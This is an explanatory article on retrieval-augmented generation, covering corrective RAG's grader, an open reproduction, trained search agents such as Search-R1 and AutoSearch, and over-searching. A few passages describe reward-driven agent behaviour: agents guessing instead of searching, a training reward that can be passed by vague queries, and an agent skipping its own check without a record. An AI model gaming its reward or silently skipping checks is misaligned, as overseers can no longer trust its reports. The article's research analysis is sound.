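The system chooses Correct if just one of the ten passages scores high. If all ten are bad and the grader has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting each one, it will accept at least one 40 percent of the time, and the system won't search the web. Incorrect is much harder to reach on PopQA, because every passage must score below −0.99, which is almost the bottom of the scale. A single passage at −0.98 is enough to make the outcome Ambiguous instead.

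### Filtering and searching again

Even a good passage contains a lot that the main model doesn't need, so the system cuts longer passages into strips of a few sentences, each meant to hold one piece of information. It leaves passages of one or two sentences whole. The same grader scores each strip for relevance to the question. The system drops strips that score below −0.5, keeps at most the five best of the rest, and joins them in order.

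For the web search, ChatGPT reduces the question to at most three keywords. In the prompt's first worked example, the question about Feilden becomes "Henry Feilden, occupation". The system sends the keywords to Google and takes five results, preferring pages from Wikipedia. The grader then picks out the relevant paragraphs of those pages the same way it filters strips.

Yan and colleagues prefer Wikipedia because other sites may be biased or unreliable. On PopQA, this makes the web search largely a second attempt at the same source, since the retriever has already searched Wikipedia and every PopQA subject has a page there. If the second search succeeds, it may be because Google found a page that the retriever missed, not because the web contains something Wikipedia lacks.

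### One question, three outcomes

Henry Master Feilden was a Conservative politician who represented Blackburn in the British Parliament in the nineteenth century. The table shows how the system would treat the question about his occupation after three different searches. The search results and scores are invented, and the thresholds are those for PopQA.

| What the retriever found | Highest score | Action | What the main model reads |
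|---|---|---|---|
| Feilden's own Wikipedia page | 0.93 | Correct | Filtered strips from the page |
| A list of Blackburn's members of Parliament | −0.40 | Ambiguous | The part of the list that names him, and web text |
| Only pages about Henry Fielding, the novelist | −0.995 | Incorrect | Web text alone |

The first search produces a score of 0.93, which is above the 0.59 threshold, so the system doesn't use the web. Suppose Feilden's page splits into three strips, about his election (0.95), his family (−0.20) and his house (−0.80). The filter drops only the strip about his house, because the others score above the fairly lenient limit of −0.5. The main model reads the remaining two and should answer that he was a politician.

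In the second case, −0.40 lies between the two thresholds. The list strongly suggests Feilden's occupation without stating it, and the web search may find his own page. If the web search fails, the main model still has the list.

In the third case, all ten passages score below −0.99 and the system discards them, so the main model never reads those passages about the novelist. The answer then depends on what Google returns for the keywords. The system searches the web only once, so it doesn't try different keywords if the web pages are also about the novelist.

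None of the three actions helps when the grader accepts a passage about a different person with the same name. Henry Wemyss Feilden was an army officer and naturalist who explored the Arctic, and a passage about him contains the right name and an occupation. If that passage scored above 0.59, the system would choose Correct, skip the web search and pass the wrong man's career to the main model. GPT-3 made the same kind of mistake when given a passage about the mathematician Michael Shelley.

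### Results on four test sets

With plain Llama 2 7B, corrective RAG scored 54.9 percent on PopQA, compared with 50.5 for one-pass retrieval. With the Llama 2 model that Asai and colleagues had trained for Self-RAG, it scored 59.8, compared with 52.8.

Yan and colleagues also combined the two methods by giving Self-RAG the filtered or replaced text instead of the original passages. All the scores in this table come from the model trained for Self-RAG.

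| Test set | One-pass | Corrective RAG | Self-RAG | Self-RAG with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (rare entities) | 52.8 | 59.8 | 54.9 | 61.8 |
| Biographies, FactScore | 59.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| PubHealth | 39.0 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 74.8 |

Combining corrective RAG with Self-RAG worked best on PopQA and biographies, probably because correction gives Self-RAG better passages, while Self-RAG selects among several candidate sentences, which corrective RAG doesn't do. For biographies, that selection seems to matter more than better passages, since Self-RAG alone beat corrective RAG alone by 7.1 points.

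The 36.6-point gain on PubHealth starts from a baseline of 39.0. Random guessing would score higher than that, so missing facts can't be the only reason the baseline is low. Yan and colleagues found that plain Llama 2 often failed to write either "true" or "false" on this test. If the trained model had similar trouble, part of the gain could come from writing one of those words more often.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, corrective RAG raised plain Llama 2's score from 43.4 to 53.7. Adding correction to the trained Self-RAG system brought no gain, as the score went from 67.3 to 67.2. Science exam questions often depend on reasoning or general knowledge that no single passage supplies, and the grader was trained on PopQA's questions about named people, places and works.

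On plain Llama 2, which lacks the training Self-RAG needs, correction raised Self-RAG's score on PopQA from 29.0 to 49.0, still below the 50.5 of ordinary one-pass retrieval.

Corrective RAG's gain on PopQA depends heavily on how well the baseline performs. In an earlier version of the paper, corrective RAG with the trained model scored 59.3, beating one-pass retrieval by 19.0 points, which puts one-pass retrieval at 40.3. In the later version, corrective RAG scored almost the same, but one-pass retrieval reached 52.8, so the gain shrank to 7.0 points. With plain Llama 2, both scores rose between versions, and the gain grew from 2.1 to 4.4 points.

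### What produces the gain?

Web access explains less than half of corrective RAG's gain over the one-pass baseline, which had only the original Wikipedia passages. When Yan and colleagues gave one-pass RAG the same web results, it reached 52.2 percent on PopQA with plain Llama 2 and 53.8 percent with the trained model. Web text by itself therefore accounts for 1.7 of the 4.4 points gained with plain Llama 2, and for 1.0 of the 7.0 gained with the trained model.

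The choice among three actions also contributes less than its place in the design suggests. Removing any one action lowered corrective RAG's score on PopQA by 0.3 to 1.7 points, with the remaining actions handling the affected questions. When Yan and colleagues removed Correct or Incorrect, they treated those questions as Ambiguous, so the main model received both filtered passages and web text. When they removed Ambiguous, they used a single threshold to divide all questions between the other two actions.

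In a more drastic test, the system treated every question as Ambiguous. It scored 52.7 with plain Llama 2 and 58.0 with the trained model, 2.2 and 1.8 points lower than when the grader chose the action. Treating every question as Ambiguous would also require a web search each time, so the grader helps avoid searches even where it adds little accuracy.

Filtering matters most. Without it, the score fell by about 5 points with either model. For plain Llama 2, that is roughly the whole advantage over one-pass retrieval, so the three actions and the web search would have added almost nothing without filtering.

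The earlier version of the paper shows the same pattern with larger drops. Removing an action lowered the score by 0.5 to 2.8 points, while removing the filter lowered it by 8.4 with plain Llama 2 and 12.3 with the trained model. Searching with the original question instead of keywords lowered it by about 2.6 points with each model, and using all the text from the web pages instead of selected paragraphs lowered it by 3.3 and 5.5 respectively. Selecting text thus had a larger effect than choosing an action, whether the text came from the first search or the second.

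The filter may also explain why the Incorrect action mattered least in that version, at 0.5 and 0.7 points. If the system treats these questions as Ambiguous, it keeps the bad passages and runs them through the filter. Each of those passages scored below −0.99 as a whole, so most of their strips will probably score below −0.5 and be removed. The main model then receives little except web text, much as it would under Incorrect.

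It is less clear that cutting passages into strips is necessary. The code that Yan and colleagues published can cut passages after a fixed number of words, cut them at the ends of sentences, or leave them whole. The example command leaves them whole, so the filter only chooses which passages to keep. The experiment without the filter removed both the cutting and the selection, so it can't separate the benefit of shorter text from the benefit of better passages.

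A newer comparison supports leaving this selection to a separate component. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared agents, models that direct their own searches, with fixed-step pipelines. The agents were worse at picking out the most useful documents than a re-ranking step, which sorts passages by relevance before the main model reads them. They were better at rewriting queries. Corrective RAG divides the work this way, using a small grader to select text and a general language model to write the keywords.

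When Yan and colleagues deliberately made the retriever worse, Self-RAG with correction lost less accuracy on PopQA than Self-RAG alone. The result is encouraging but not surprising, since they degraded only the first search and left Google intact. The advantage might disappear for searches of a company's private files, because the web can't supply a missing document.

### How accurate is the grader?

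Yan and colleagues found that the grader correctly judged the quality of search results for PopQA questions 84.3 percent of the time. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) scored 58.0 percent with a simple instruction, 62.4 percent when asked to think step by step, and 64.7 percent with four worked examples. One of those examples showed a near miss to reject, in which the question asks who wrote *Skin* but the passage describes a book called *The Skin We're In*.

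This comparison gave the T5 grader a large advantage. It had trained on thousands of PopQA questions, and Yan and colleagues collected its training labels by a method similar to the one they used for the test set. ChatGPT was asked whether the document had the exact information needed to answer the question, while the labels were based on the title of the subject's page. If a passage came from Henry Feilden's page but never mentioned his occupation, ChatGPT could correctly reject it and still be marked wrong.

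The result therefore shows that a small model can learn PopQA's labels well, but not that it judges relevance better than a large one in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also far behind current models. For a new kind of question, a developer must choose between a grader that is cheap to run but needs suitable training data and a more expensive one that needs only an instruction.

Software toolkits have tended to avoid training a grader. LlamaIndex's *Corrective RAG Workflow*, for example, follows the outline of the method but uses GPT-4 to judge relevance and Tavily, a commercial service, to search the web. The T5 grader's published accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how such a system will perform. Its thresholds don't carry over either, because they apply to the scores of one fine-tuned model.

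### An open reproduction

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system from freely available parts. The reproduction kept the original T5 grader and PopQA thresholds, but replaced Llama 2 with Phi-3-mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters, and Google search with Wikipedia search. It used simple text rules instead of ChatGPT to extract the name to search for.

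| Method | PopQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass retrieval, Phi-3-mini | 51.4 | 84.8 |
| Corrective RAG, Phi-3-mini | 54.4 | 85.2 |
| Corrective RAG with Wikipedia search, Phi-3-mini | 53.2 | not reported |
| Original corrective RAG, plain Llama 2 7B | 54.9 | 53.7 |

The two models score about the same on PopQA both with correction (54.4 and 54.9) and without it (51.4 and 50.5). Yalavarthi takes the closeness of the corrected scores as a sign that the correction mechanism matters more than the choice of main model, but those scores would have been close unless correction had helped one model much more than the other.

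The run that scored 54.4 also used no web search. When the grader rejected every passage, Phi-3-mini apparently answered from memory, so the run tested grading and filtering but not the replacement of bad passages. Some of the 3-point gain may come from having more passages to draw on rather than from filtering, because the one-pass baseline read only the top passage, while the corrective system could select up to five strips from all the retrieved passages.

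Yalavarthi ran each experiment once and reports no confidence intervals. The gain on PopQA is about 42 of 1,385 questions. On ARC-Challenge it is about 5 of 1,172, far too few to call the improvement "consistent". Phi-3-mini could evidently answer most of the science questions already, so better passages could not help much.

The results for each action on PopQA, again without web search, were as follows:

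| Action | Accuracy | Right answers | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.1% | 589 of 754 | 54.4% |
| Incorrect | 36.1% | 91 of 252 | 18.2% |
| Ambiguous | 19.3% | 73 of 379 | 27.4% |

Yalavarthi compares the 78.1 percent in the Correct group with one-pass retrieval's 51.4 percent and calls the difference a 26.7-point improvement. This is a mistake, because 51.4 percent is the average over all questions, including those for which the search failed. The Correct group contains the questions for which the grader thought the search had succeeded, and one-pass retrieval should do well on those too. If the two systems had performed equally on the other groups, one-pass retrieval would have scored about 73 percent in the Correct group, and the improvement there would be about 5 points. The 78.1 percent is still evidence that the grader separates easier questions from harder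 ones.

Yalavarthi's figures for Wikipedia search are inconsistent. Accuracy in the Ambiguous group reportedly rose from 19.3 to 23.0 percent, a gain of 3.7 points, but the paper gives the gain as 4.7. That increase would add about 14 correct answers, yet the total score fell from 54.4 to 53.2, a loss of about 17. For both to be true, the other two groups would have had to lose about 30 correct answers between them, and Yalavarthi doesn't explain how.

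Whichever figure is right, the extra search did little for the questions that needed it. It found a page for 82.3 percent of the Ambiguous questions, but the system still answered fewer than a quarter of them correctly. Evidently, the search often found the wrong page, or the system failed to get the answer from the right one.

### Matching names and transferring to science

Yalavarthi also examined what the grader responds to, using SHAP, which estimates how much each input token raises or lowers a model's score. When the question about Henry Feilden came with his Wikipedia article, "Henry" raised the score by 0.150 and "occupation" raised it by 0.109, but when it came with a passage about mitochondria, "Henry" lowered the score by 0.280. Yalavarthi concludes that the grader mainly checks whether the names in the question and the passage match.

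This is plausible because the grader's positive training examples were chosen by the title of the subject's page, so matching names would have been an easy way to get most of them right. But the analysis covers only nine pairs of questions and passages, and one doesn't fit well. When the question was "Who directed Titanic?" and the passage had the correct facts, the first part of "Titanic" lowered the score by 0.459, even though the name appeared in both texts. Yalavarthi suggests that film titles were rare in the training data. But PopQA includes questions about film directors, so that explanation needs checking against the data.

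On ARC-Challenge, the grader put 88.3 percent of the questions in the Ambiguous group, compared with 27.4 percent on PopQA. It seems to have been largely unable to tell useful science passages from useless ones, and a grader that relies on names would do poorly on questions that contain none. With so many questions in one group, the system would search the web for nearly all of them, and grading the search results would add almost nothing.

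The thresholds probably account for some of this failure. Yalavarthi used PopQA's values of 0.59 and −0.99 for the science questions, whereas Yan and colleagues had used 0.5 and −0.91. If a question's best passage scored −0.95, it would be graded Incorrect under the original thresholds but Ambiguous in the reproduction. We can't tell how many questions this affected without the distribution of scores.

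Accuracy on PopQA also varied enormously with the type of question:

| Type of question | Most common action | Accuracy | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Correct | 85.8% | 274 |
| Sport | Correct | 73.0% | 196 |
| Occupation | Correct | 61.2% | 121 |
| Religion | Correct | 5.0% | 40 |
| Author | Ambiguous | 40.2% | 234 |
| Director | Ambiguous | 28.9% | 90 |
| Genre | Ambiguous | 22.3% | 112 |

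Some of the high scores have little to do with retrieval. Even when the grader rejected every passage, Phi-3-mini answered 73 percent of the country questions and 55 percent of the sport questions correctly. Many of these are easy to guess from the name alone, such as "What sport does Kiribati men's national basketball team play?", a PopQA-style question in Yan and colleagues' keyword prompt. Questions about authors, composers and directors are harder to guess from a name, and Phi-3-mini got none of them right when the grader rejected every passage.

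The grader most often chose Correct for the religion questions, yet the system got only 2 of the 40 right. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were about the right subject but didn't mention the person's religion. A grader trained to recognise the subject's page would accept such passages, and the system wouldn't then search the web, because it never does so after a grade of Correct.

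## What changes when a reasoning model runs its own searches?

Self-RAG trained a model to request passages, but a program outside the model still compared probabilities with a threshold and scored the candidate sentences. A search agent works without most of that outside program. It is a model that writes search queries as it reasons, reads the results and continues until it is ready to answer. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from pipelines by who controls the order of the steps. A pipeline's designer fixes the order in advance, including any loops, while an agent chooses each step as it works.

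A similar method from 2023, FLARE-instruct, prompted GPT-3.5 to write search commands, but GPT-3.5 wrote them badly. Since then, developers have produced reasoning models, and researchers have begun to train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. This training needs only questions with known answers, not the labelled examples of when to search that Self-RAG needed.

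### Search-o1, a prompted agent

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Search-o1*, started from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. On hard science questions, it wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average, which they took as a sign of gaps in its knowledge. They gave it instructions for searching, with no further training. The loop is as follows:

1. The model reasons until it writes a query between two special markers.
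2. The program pauses the model and sends the query to Bing, which returns up to ten results.
3. In a separate call, the same model reads the pages together with the query and the reasoning so far, and writes down only what is useful.
4. The program inserts that text into the reasoning, and the model continues from there.

In one example from the paper, the model has to count the carbon atoms in the product of a three-step chemical reaction. It can't recall the structure of one of the starting compounds, so it searches for "structure of trans-Cinnamaldehyde". A search with the original question would probably have missed that structure.

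Step 3, which Li and colleagues call Reason-in-Documents, does a similar job to corrective RAG's filter. But it rewrites the retrieved pages instead of selecting parts of them, so it can add mistakes.

The table shows exact-match scores for QwQ-32B. Bamboogle is a set of complex questions that Google answered incorrectly. The "simple agent" runs its own searches but has no Reason-in-Documents step. It reads short extracts from the search results and chooses which pages to open.

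| Test set | No retrieval | One-pass | Simple agent | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA | 53.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| HotpotQA | 25.4 | 34.2 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.4 | 35.6 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| MuSiQue | 9.0 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Bamboogle | 38.4 | 55.2 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

On the first two sets, whose questions each need one fact, Search-o1 averaged 48.7 and one-pass retrieval averaged 47.6. Search-o1's gain is on questions that need several facts, and more than half of it comes from 2WikiMultihopQA.

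It's less clear that the improvement comes from using a reasoning model. Li and colleagues also ran the simple agent on Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, and its average on the four multi-fact sets was almost the same as QwQ's (41.9 and 41.8). But on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, searching for itself raised QwQ's score from 58.6 percent with one-pass retrieval to 61.6, while Qwen2.5's fell from 47.5 to 47.0. The full Search-o1 reached 63.6 percent, ten more questions out of 198 than one-pass retrieval. On programming problems it scored 33.0, the same as QwQ without any retrieval.

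### A two-step question

The table follows "Why did the founder of Versus die?" through a search agent. The wording and the search results are invented.

| Step | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reasons that it doesn't know who founded Versus | Whether to search |
| 2 | It writes the query "Versus fashion label founder" | What to search for |
| 3 | The program inserts two passages about the label and one about a rock band called Versus | None |
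| 4 | The agent sets the band aside and concludes that Gianni Versace founded the label | Whether to trust the passages |
| 5 | It reasons that it still needs the cause of death and searches for "Gianni Versace cause of death" | Whether to search, and for what |
| 6 | The program inserts a passage about his murder in Miami Beach in 1997 | None |
| 7 | The agent compares its answer with the passage and replies that he was shot | Whether the passages support the answer |

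The same model makes all four decisions in one stretch of text, so each decision can draw on everything before it. If the first search had returned only pages about the band, the agent could have tried other keywords. Corrective RAG searches the web only once, and Self-RAG can't reword its query at all.

However, steps 4 and 7 happen only if the model writes them. Corrective RAG gives every passage a score that a developer can inspect, whereas an agent's grade is at best a sentence in its reasoning, and the agent may skip the check without leaving a record.

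### Search-R1 and the reward for a right answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its loop is simpler than Search-o1's. When the model writes a query, the program inserts the top three Wikipedia passages unedited. When the model writes an answer, the loop ends. If the model produces neither, the program inserts a sentence in the model's voice that admits the error and resolves to rethink. A limit on the number of actions prevents endless searching.

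The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model)

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and the constant β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

Jin and colleagues used two training algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in five is right, the average reward is 0.2, so the right attempt scores 0.8 above average and the others 0.2 below it, before a scaling step. Training then makes the text of the right attempt more likely and the text of the others less likely. PPO, the default in their experiments, replaces the group average with a learned estimate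 of how well an attempt is going.

Retrieved passages sit in the middle of the model's own text, so training that treated both alike would reward or penalize the model for sentences that came from Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues therefore leave the retrieved tokens out of the training loss, much as Asai and colleagues did with Self-RAG. Search-R1's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 percent exact match with this masking and 34.3 percent without it.

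The choice of algorithm mattered almost as much. The same model reached only 35.0 percent with GRPO, although Qwen's instruction-tuned version did slightly better with GRPO (39.6 percent) than with PPO (38.5 percent). Differences this large between training runs are a reason to be cautious about small differences between methods.

### Comparison on the same base model

Jin and colleagues compared several approaches using Qwen2.5 7B and the same retriever. They took the training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The figures are exact-match scores, and the average covers all seven test sets, including three that the table omits.

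| Method | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 13.4 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 18.1 |
| One-pass retrieval | 34.9 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 30.4 |
| IRCoT | 22.4 | 30.1 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 23.9 |
| Search-o1's method | 15.1 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 29.7 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 43.1 |

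Search-R1 beat one-pass retrieval by an average of 12.7 points. In the same comparison, Search-o1's prompting did worse than one-pass retrieval, although it had worked with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A small ordinary model evidently needs training before it can run its own searches well.

The comparison includes only one of the earlier adaptive methods, IRCoT, which searches after each reasoning step, and its result looks too low. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that IRCoT with Llama 3.1 8B did better than one-pass retrieval on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, though they accepted any answer that contained the reference answer, a looser rule than exact match. The table leaves out FLARE, Self-RAG and corrective RAG, so it can't show whether a trained agent beats them under the same conditions.

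The one-pass baseline also had no training on these tasks. Reinforcement learning without search raised the score on Natural Questions from 13.4 to 29.7, so a good part of Search-R1's gain may come from learning to give short answers in the expected form. A fairer baseline would give a model passages retrieved in one pass and train it with the same reward.

### How many searches does the accuracy take?

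*AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Search-R1 and counted its searches. The paper's own agent, also called AutoSearch, has an extra reward for stopping early. The table shows exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, with searches per question in brackets. The one-pass figures come from Jin and colleagues, who used the same retriever, Wikipedia copy and number of passages.

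| Test set | One-pass | Search-R1 | AutoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9 (1) | 47.6 (1.98) | 47.6 (1.05) |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 (1) | 63.7 (1.86) | 65.8 (1.04) |
| PopQA | 39.2 (1) | 45.7 (1.95) | 46.3 (1.09) |
| HotpotQA | 29.9 (1) | 43.7 (2.65) | 42.7 (1.34) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 23.5 (1) | 38.7 (3.15) | 43.6 (1.58) |
| Bamboogle | 20.8 (1) | 41.1 (2.56) | 41.9 (1.53) |

On Natural Questions, AutoSearch scored 12.7 points higher than one-pass retrieval with almost the same number of searches, so extra searching can't explain the gain. The agent may write queries that work better than the original question, or it may have learned to read the passages and phrase its answers better.

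On single-fact questions, AutoSearch did as well as Search-R1 or better with half as many searches, so Search-R1's second search brought no visible benefit. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Search-R1 again made twice as many searches as AutoSearch and scored lower.

### Why agents search too much or too little

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can lead it to both over-search and under-search. It over-searches when it runs searches that don't improve the answer, and under-searches when it relies on memory or guesswork though a search was necessary.

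Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and loses *c* for each search. Another search is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than *c*. In Search-R1, *c* is zero, so even a search that raises the chance from 90.0 to 90.1 percent is worthwhile. A useless search isn't penalized, and if the attempt succeeds, it is rewarded along with the rest of the attempt. Jin and colleagues found that the model searched more often as training went on.

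A high search penalty causes the opposite problem. With *c* at 0.2, the model maximizes its expected reward by skipping a search that would raise its chance of answering correctly from 50 to 65 percent.

The model can also learn to search too little, even when the reward doesn't penalize searching. If it guesses a fact correctly instead of looking it up, it still gets the full reward. On hard questions every attempt may fail, and then an attempt that found the first of two facts gets no more reward than one that never searched. This may be why the version of Search-R1 trained from a 3-billion-parameter base model beat one-pass retrieval by 5.8 points on Natural Questions but by only 0.2 on MuSiQue, whose questions need several linked facts.

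Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measured both faults in two trained agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on four sets of multi-fact questions. They split each agent's reasoning into steps. If a step included a search, they asked the model to answer the sub-question from memory and the preceding text instead. If it didn't, they checked whether what the model wrote was correct.

| Agent (7 billion parameters) | Searches it could have done without | Errors in steps without a search |
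|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63.0% |
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34.0% |

The errors seem the more serious problem, because they can lead to wrong answers as well as wasted searches. But some may come from faulty reasoning that no search would have prevented. The figures for unnecessary searches also need careful interpretation. Search-R1 could have answered 27.7 percent of its sub-questions from memory, but it had no certain way to tell beforehand which ones. It is reasonable for a model to check an answer it is unsure of, even if the answer turns out to be right.

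The right number of searches depends on the question and the model. Sun and colleagues made Qwen2.5-14B search a fixed number of times. On Natural Questions, one search was nearly enough, while on Bamboogle, accuracy rose up to the third search and then fell. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was still rising at the largest number of searches they tried.

### Rewards for confidence and economy

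Wu and colleagues first tried adding confidence to the reward. They measured confidence as the lowest token probability in an attempt's search queries, and rewarded the attempt only if its answer was right and this probability was above 0.4. FLARE applies the same measure to a draft sentence and searches when the probability is low. Here, a low probability counts against the attempt, on the theory that it is a sign that the model hasn't identified what information it needs.

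They continued training a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model with this reward and, for comparison, with the ordinary one. Average exact match on seven test sets was 34.4 percent with the confidence term and 30.9 percent without it. The error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0 to 34.7 percent, but the rate of unnecessary searches barely changed, from 21.1 to 19.9 percent. The reward had to be introduced after initial training, because a model trained on it from the beginning didn't learn to search effectively.

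Much of the same team then tried judging each step. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, have the agent mark off its steps in a fixed format. During training, the system puts each search query to the agent as a question on its own. If a separate language model finds that the answer from memory agrees with what the agent concluded after searching, the search counts as unnecessary. Another check looks for factual or logical errors in the steps without a search. For a correct answer in the right format, the reward is

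reward = 1 + λ × (good steps / all steps)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 0.4 (an invented value), an attempt with three good steps out of four earns 1.3. A wrong answer gets no bonus however few searches it took, so the agent can't profit by giving up on searching.

The abstract reports that unnecessary searches fell to 2.3 percent, from over 27 percent in earlier agents. Average accuracy was 67.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, counting as correct any answer that contains the reference answer. The drop in unnecessary searches is impressive, but training rewarded the agent for passing the same test used to measure it. A search passes if the model couldn't have answered the query alone, so a search with a query too vague to answer would also pass.

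During training, AutoSearch has the agent write a provisional answer after every search. The first correct answer shows how many searches the agent needed, which is the depth at which it could have stopped. Each search up to that depth adds about 0.4 divided by the depth, minus 0.05, to the reward, and each later search subtracts 0.1. Stopping correctly after one search therefore adds 0.35, and stopping correctly after two adds 0.30 in total. If the agent never finds the answer, each search adds 0.025 to encourage it to keep looking. Another term rewards searches that bring the provisional answer closer to the reference answer.

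Sun and colleagues retrained their 3-billion-parameter model without the bonus and penalty for search depth. It made 3.28 searches per question and scored 43.3 percent, compared with 1.36 searches and 44.3 percent for the version trained with both. This is the clearest evidence that such incentives can remove most of the extra searching without hurting accuracy, although it comes from short factual questions.

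Their comparison with HiPRAG is much less convincing. In their reproduction, HiPRAG's 3-billion-parameter models averaged 7.9 and 13.1 percent exact match, whereas Wu and colleagues reported 65.4 percent under the looser scoring rule. Wordy answers could explain part of this gap, but the reproduction may also have been flawed.

AutoSearch decides when to stop searching, but it doesn't learn when to answer from memory. Every provisional answer comes after a search, so the reward never identifies questions that needed no search. The agent averaged at least one search per question on every test set, even TriviaQA.

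Other teams have tried different incentives. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), R1-Searcher++ rewards the correct attempt that used the fewest searches, while ParallelSearch splits a question into sub-queries that run at the same time. ParallelSearch mainly saves waiting time.

### Questions that no search can answer

A search agent can also waste effort on questions such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", where it should point out the false premise. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions for *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Half were unanswerable because they rested on a false premise, left out necessary context or asked about something nobody knows. They ran nine models on the questions with and without a search tool. On average, searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions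 from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent.

One reason may be that documents rarely state that a question has no answer. Only 13 to 22 percent of the passages retrieved for the unanswerable questions gave any sign of this. When all the passages did, the models declined to answer about 90 percent of the time or more. An agent that finds nothing may therefore conclude that it hasn't searched hard enough. GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to decline to answer an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones in the same conversation.

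### What outside tests reveal about commercial models

Xie and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and a "deep research" version of o4-mini. They let o4-mini search up to 19 times. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its performance on unanswerable questions kept getting worse.

They measured how many tokens a model used per correct response, counting each token it wrote in full, each token it read as a quarter of a token and each search as 500. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled this figure, from 517 to 1,492, but changed accuracy by only about a point. They suggest that deeper reasoning encourages over-searching, but the measure also counts the reasoning itself, so it would have risen even if o4-mini had searched no more often. The deep research version, which searches by default, reached 38,900,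 about 38 times the figure for o4-mini with ordinary search.

These results describe OpenAI's models more than its assistants. Xie and colleagues gave o4-mini their own search tool and mostly used Wikipedia, whereas an assistant comes with its developer's instructions and search service. Jin and colleagues published Search-R1's prompt, reward and training questions, so other researchers can trace behavior such as the needless second search to its likely cause. Counting a commercial model's searches can't show whether its developer rewarded fewer searches during training, limited the number of searches or added a separate component that decides when to search.

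### Are separate triggers and graders still useful?

The case for dropping retrieval triggers is strongest for questions that take several steps to answer. A trigger such as FLARE's uses token probabilities to detect missing information, and does so poorly, while an agent can work out which fact it needs and search for it.

An explicit check can correct an agent's habits. Xie and colleagues had six models judge whether a question was answerable before answering it. The models correctly declined to answer 61.5 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.2 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. The cost per correct response fell by about 9 percent. Including examples of good refusals in the prompt worked slightly better. Either change takes a few lines of text, whereas changing the habits of an agent like AutoSearch requires retraining it.

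Checks of this kind are now also used in training. HiPRAG's judge and AutoSearch's test of provisional answers both grade the agent, but neither runs once the agent is in use. The finished agent therefore takes less compute to run, but its operators have no such score to monitor when it gets unfamiliar questions.

The evidence is less clear on whether an agent needs help selecting and reading passages. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* found agents worse than a re-ranking step at picking out useful documents. Search-o1 averaged 44.0 on multi-fact questions with its separate reading step and 41.8 without it, but the agent without it also started from short extracts, so the reading step may not explain the whole gain. For a small model without special training, the evidence favours keeping the pipeline, since Qwen2.5 7B did better with one automatic search than with Search-o1's prompt.

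## Can a model reliably judge whether its answer is supported?

Self-RAG rates the passages it reads and the sentences it writes, corrective RAG grades passages, and a search agent may compare its answer with what it found. These checks are only as good as the judgement of the model that makes them, and support is easy to confuse with relevance, sufficiency and truth. A passage is relevant if it is about the subject of the question, and sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. It supports a sentence if the sentence follows from what the passage says, but the sentence can still be false if the passage is wrong.

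Rory Tapner, the businessman whose biography Self-RAG got wrong, was chief executive of the bank Coutts until Alison Rose replaced him in February 2015. This table shows invented passages and answers for the question "Who was chief executive of Coutts in March 2015?"

| Passage | Answer | Relevant | Sufficient | Supports the answer | Answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A history of a different bank | Alison Rose | no | no | no | yes |
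| A description of Coutts's customers | Alison Rose | yes | no | no | yes |
| A biography with the correct dates | Rory Tapner | yes | yes | no | no |
| A profile claiming that Tapner stayed until 2016 | Rory Tapner | yes | yes | yes | no |

A checker that reads only the question, the passage and the answer would approve the answer in the last row, and the passage does support it. Finding the mistake takes another source, or a model that already knows when Tapner left. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the cited document is wrong. The first two answers, by contrast, are true, but a reader can't confirm them from the passage.

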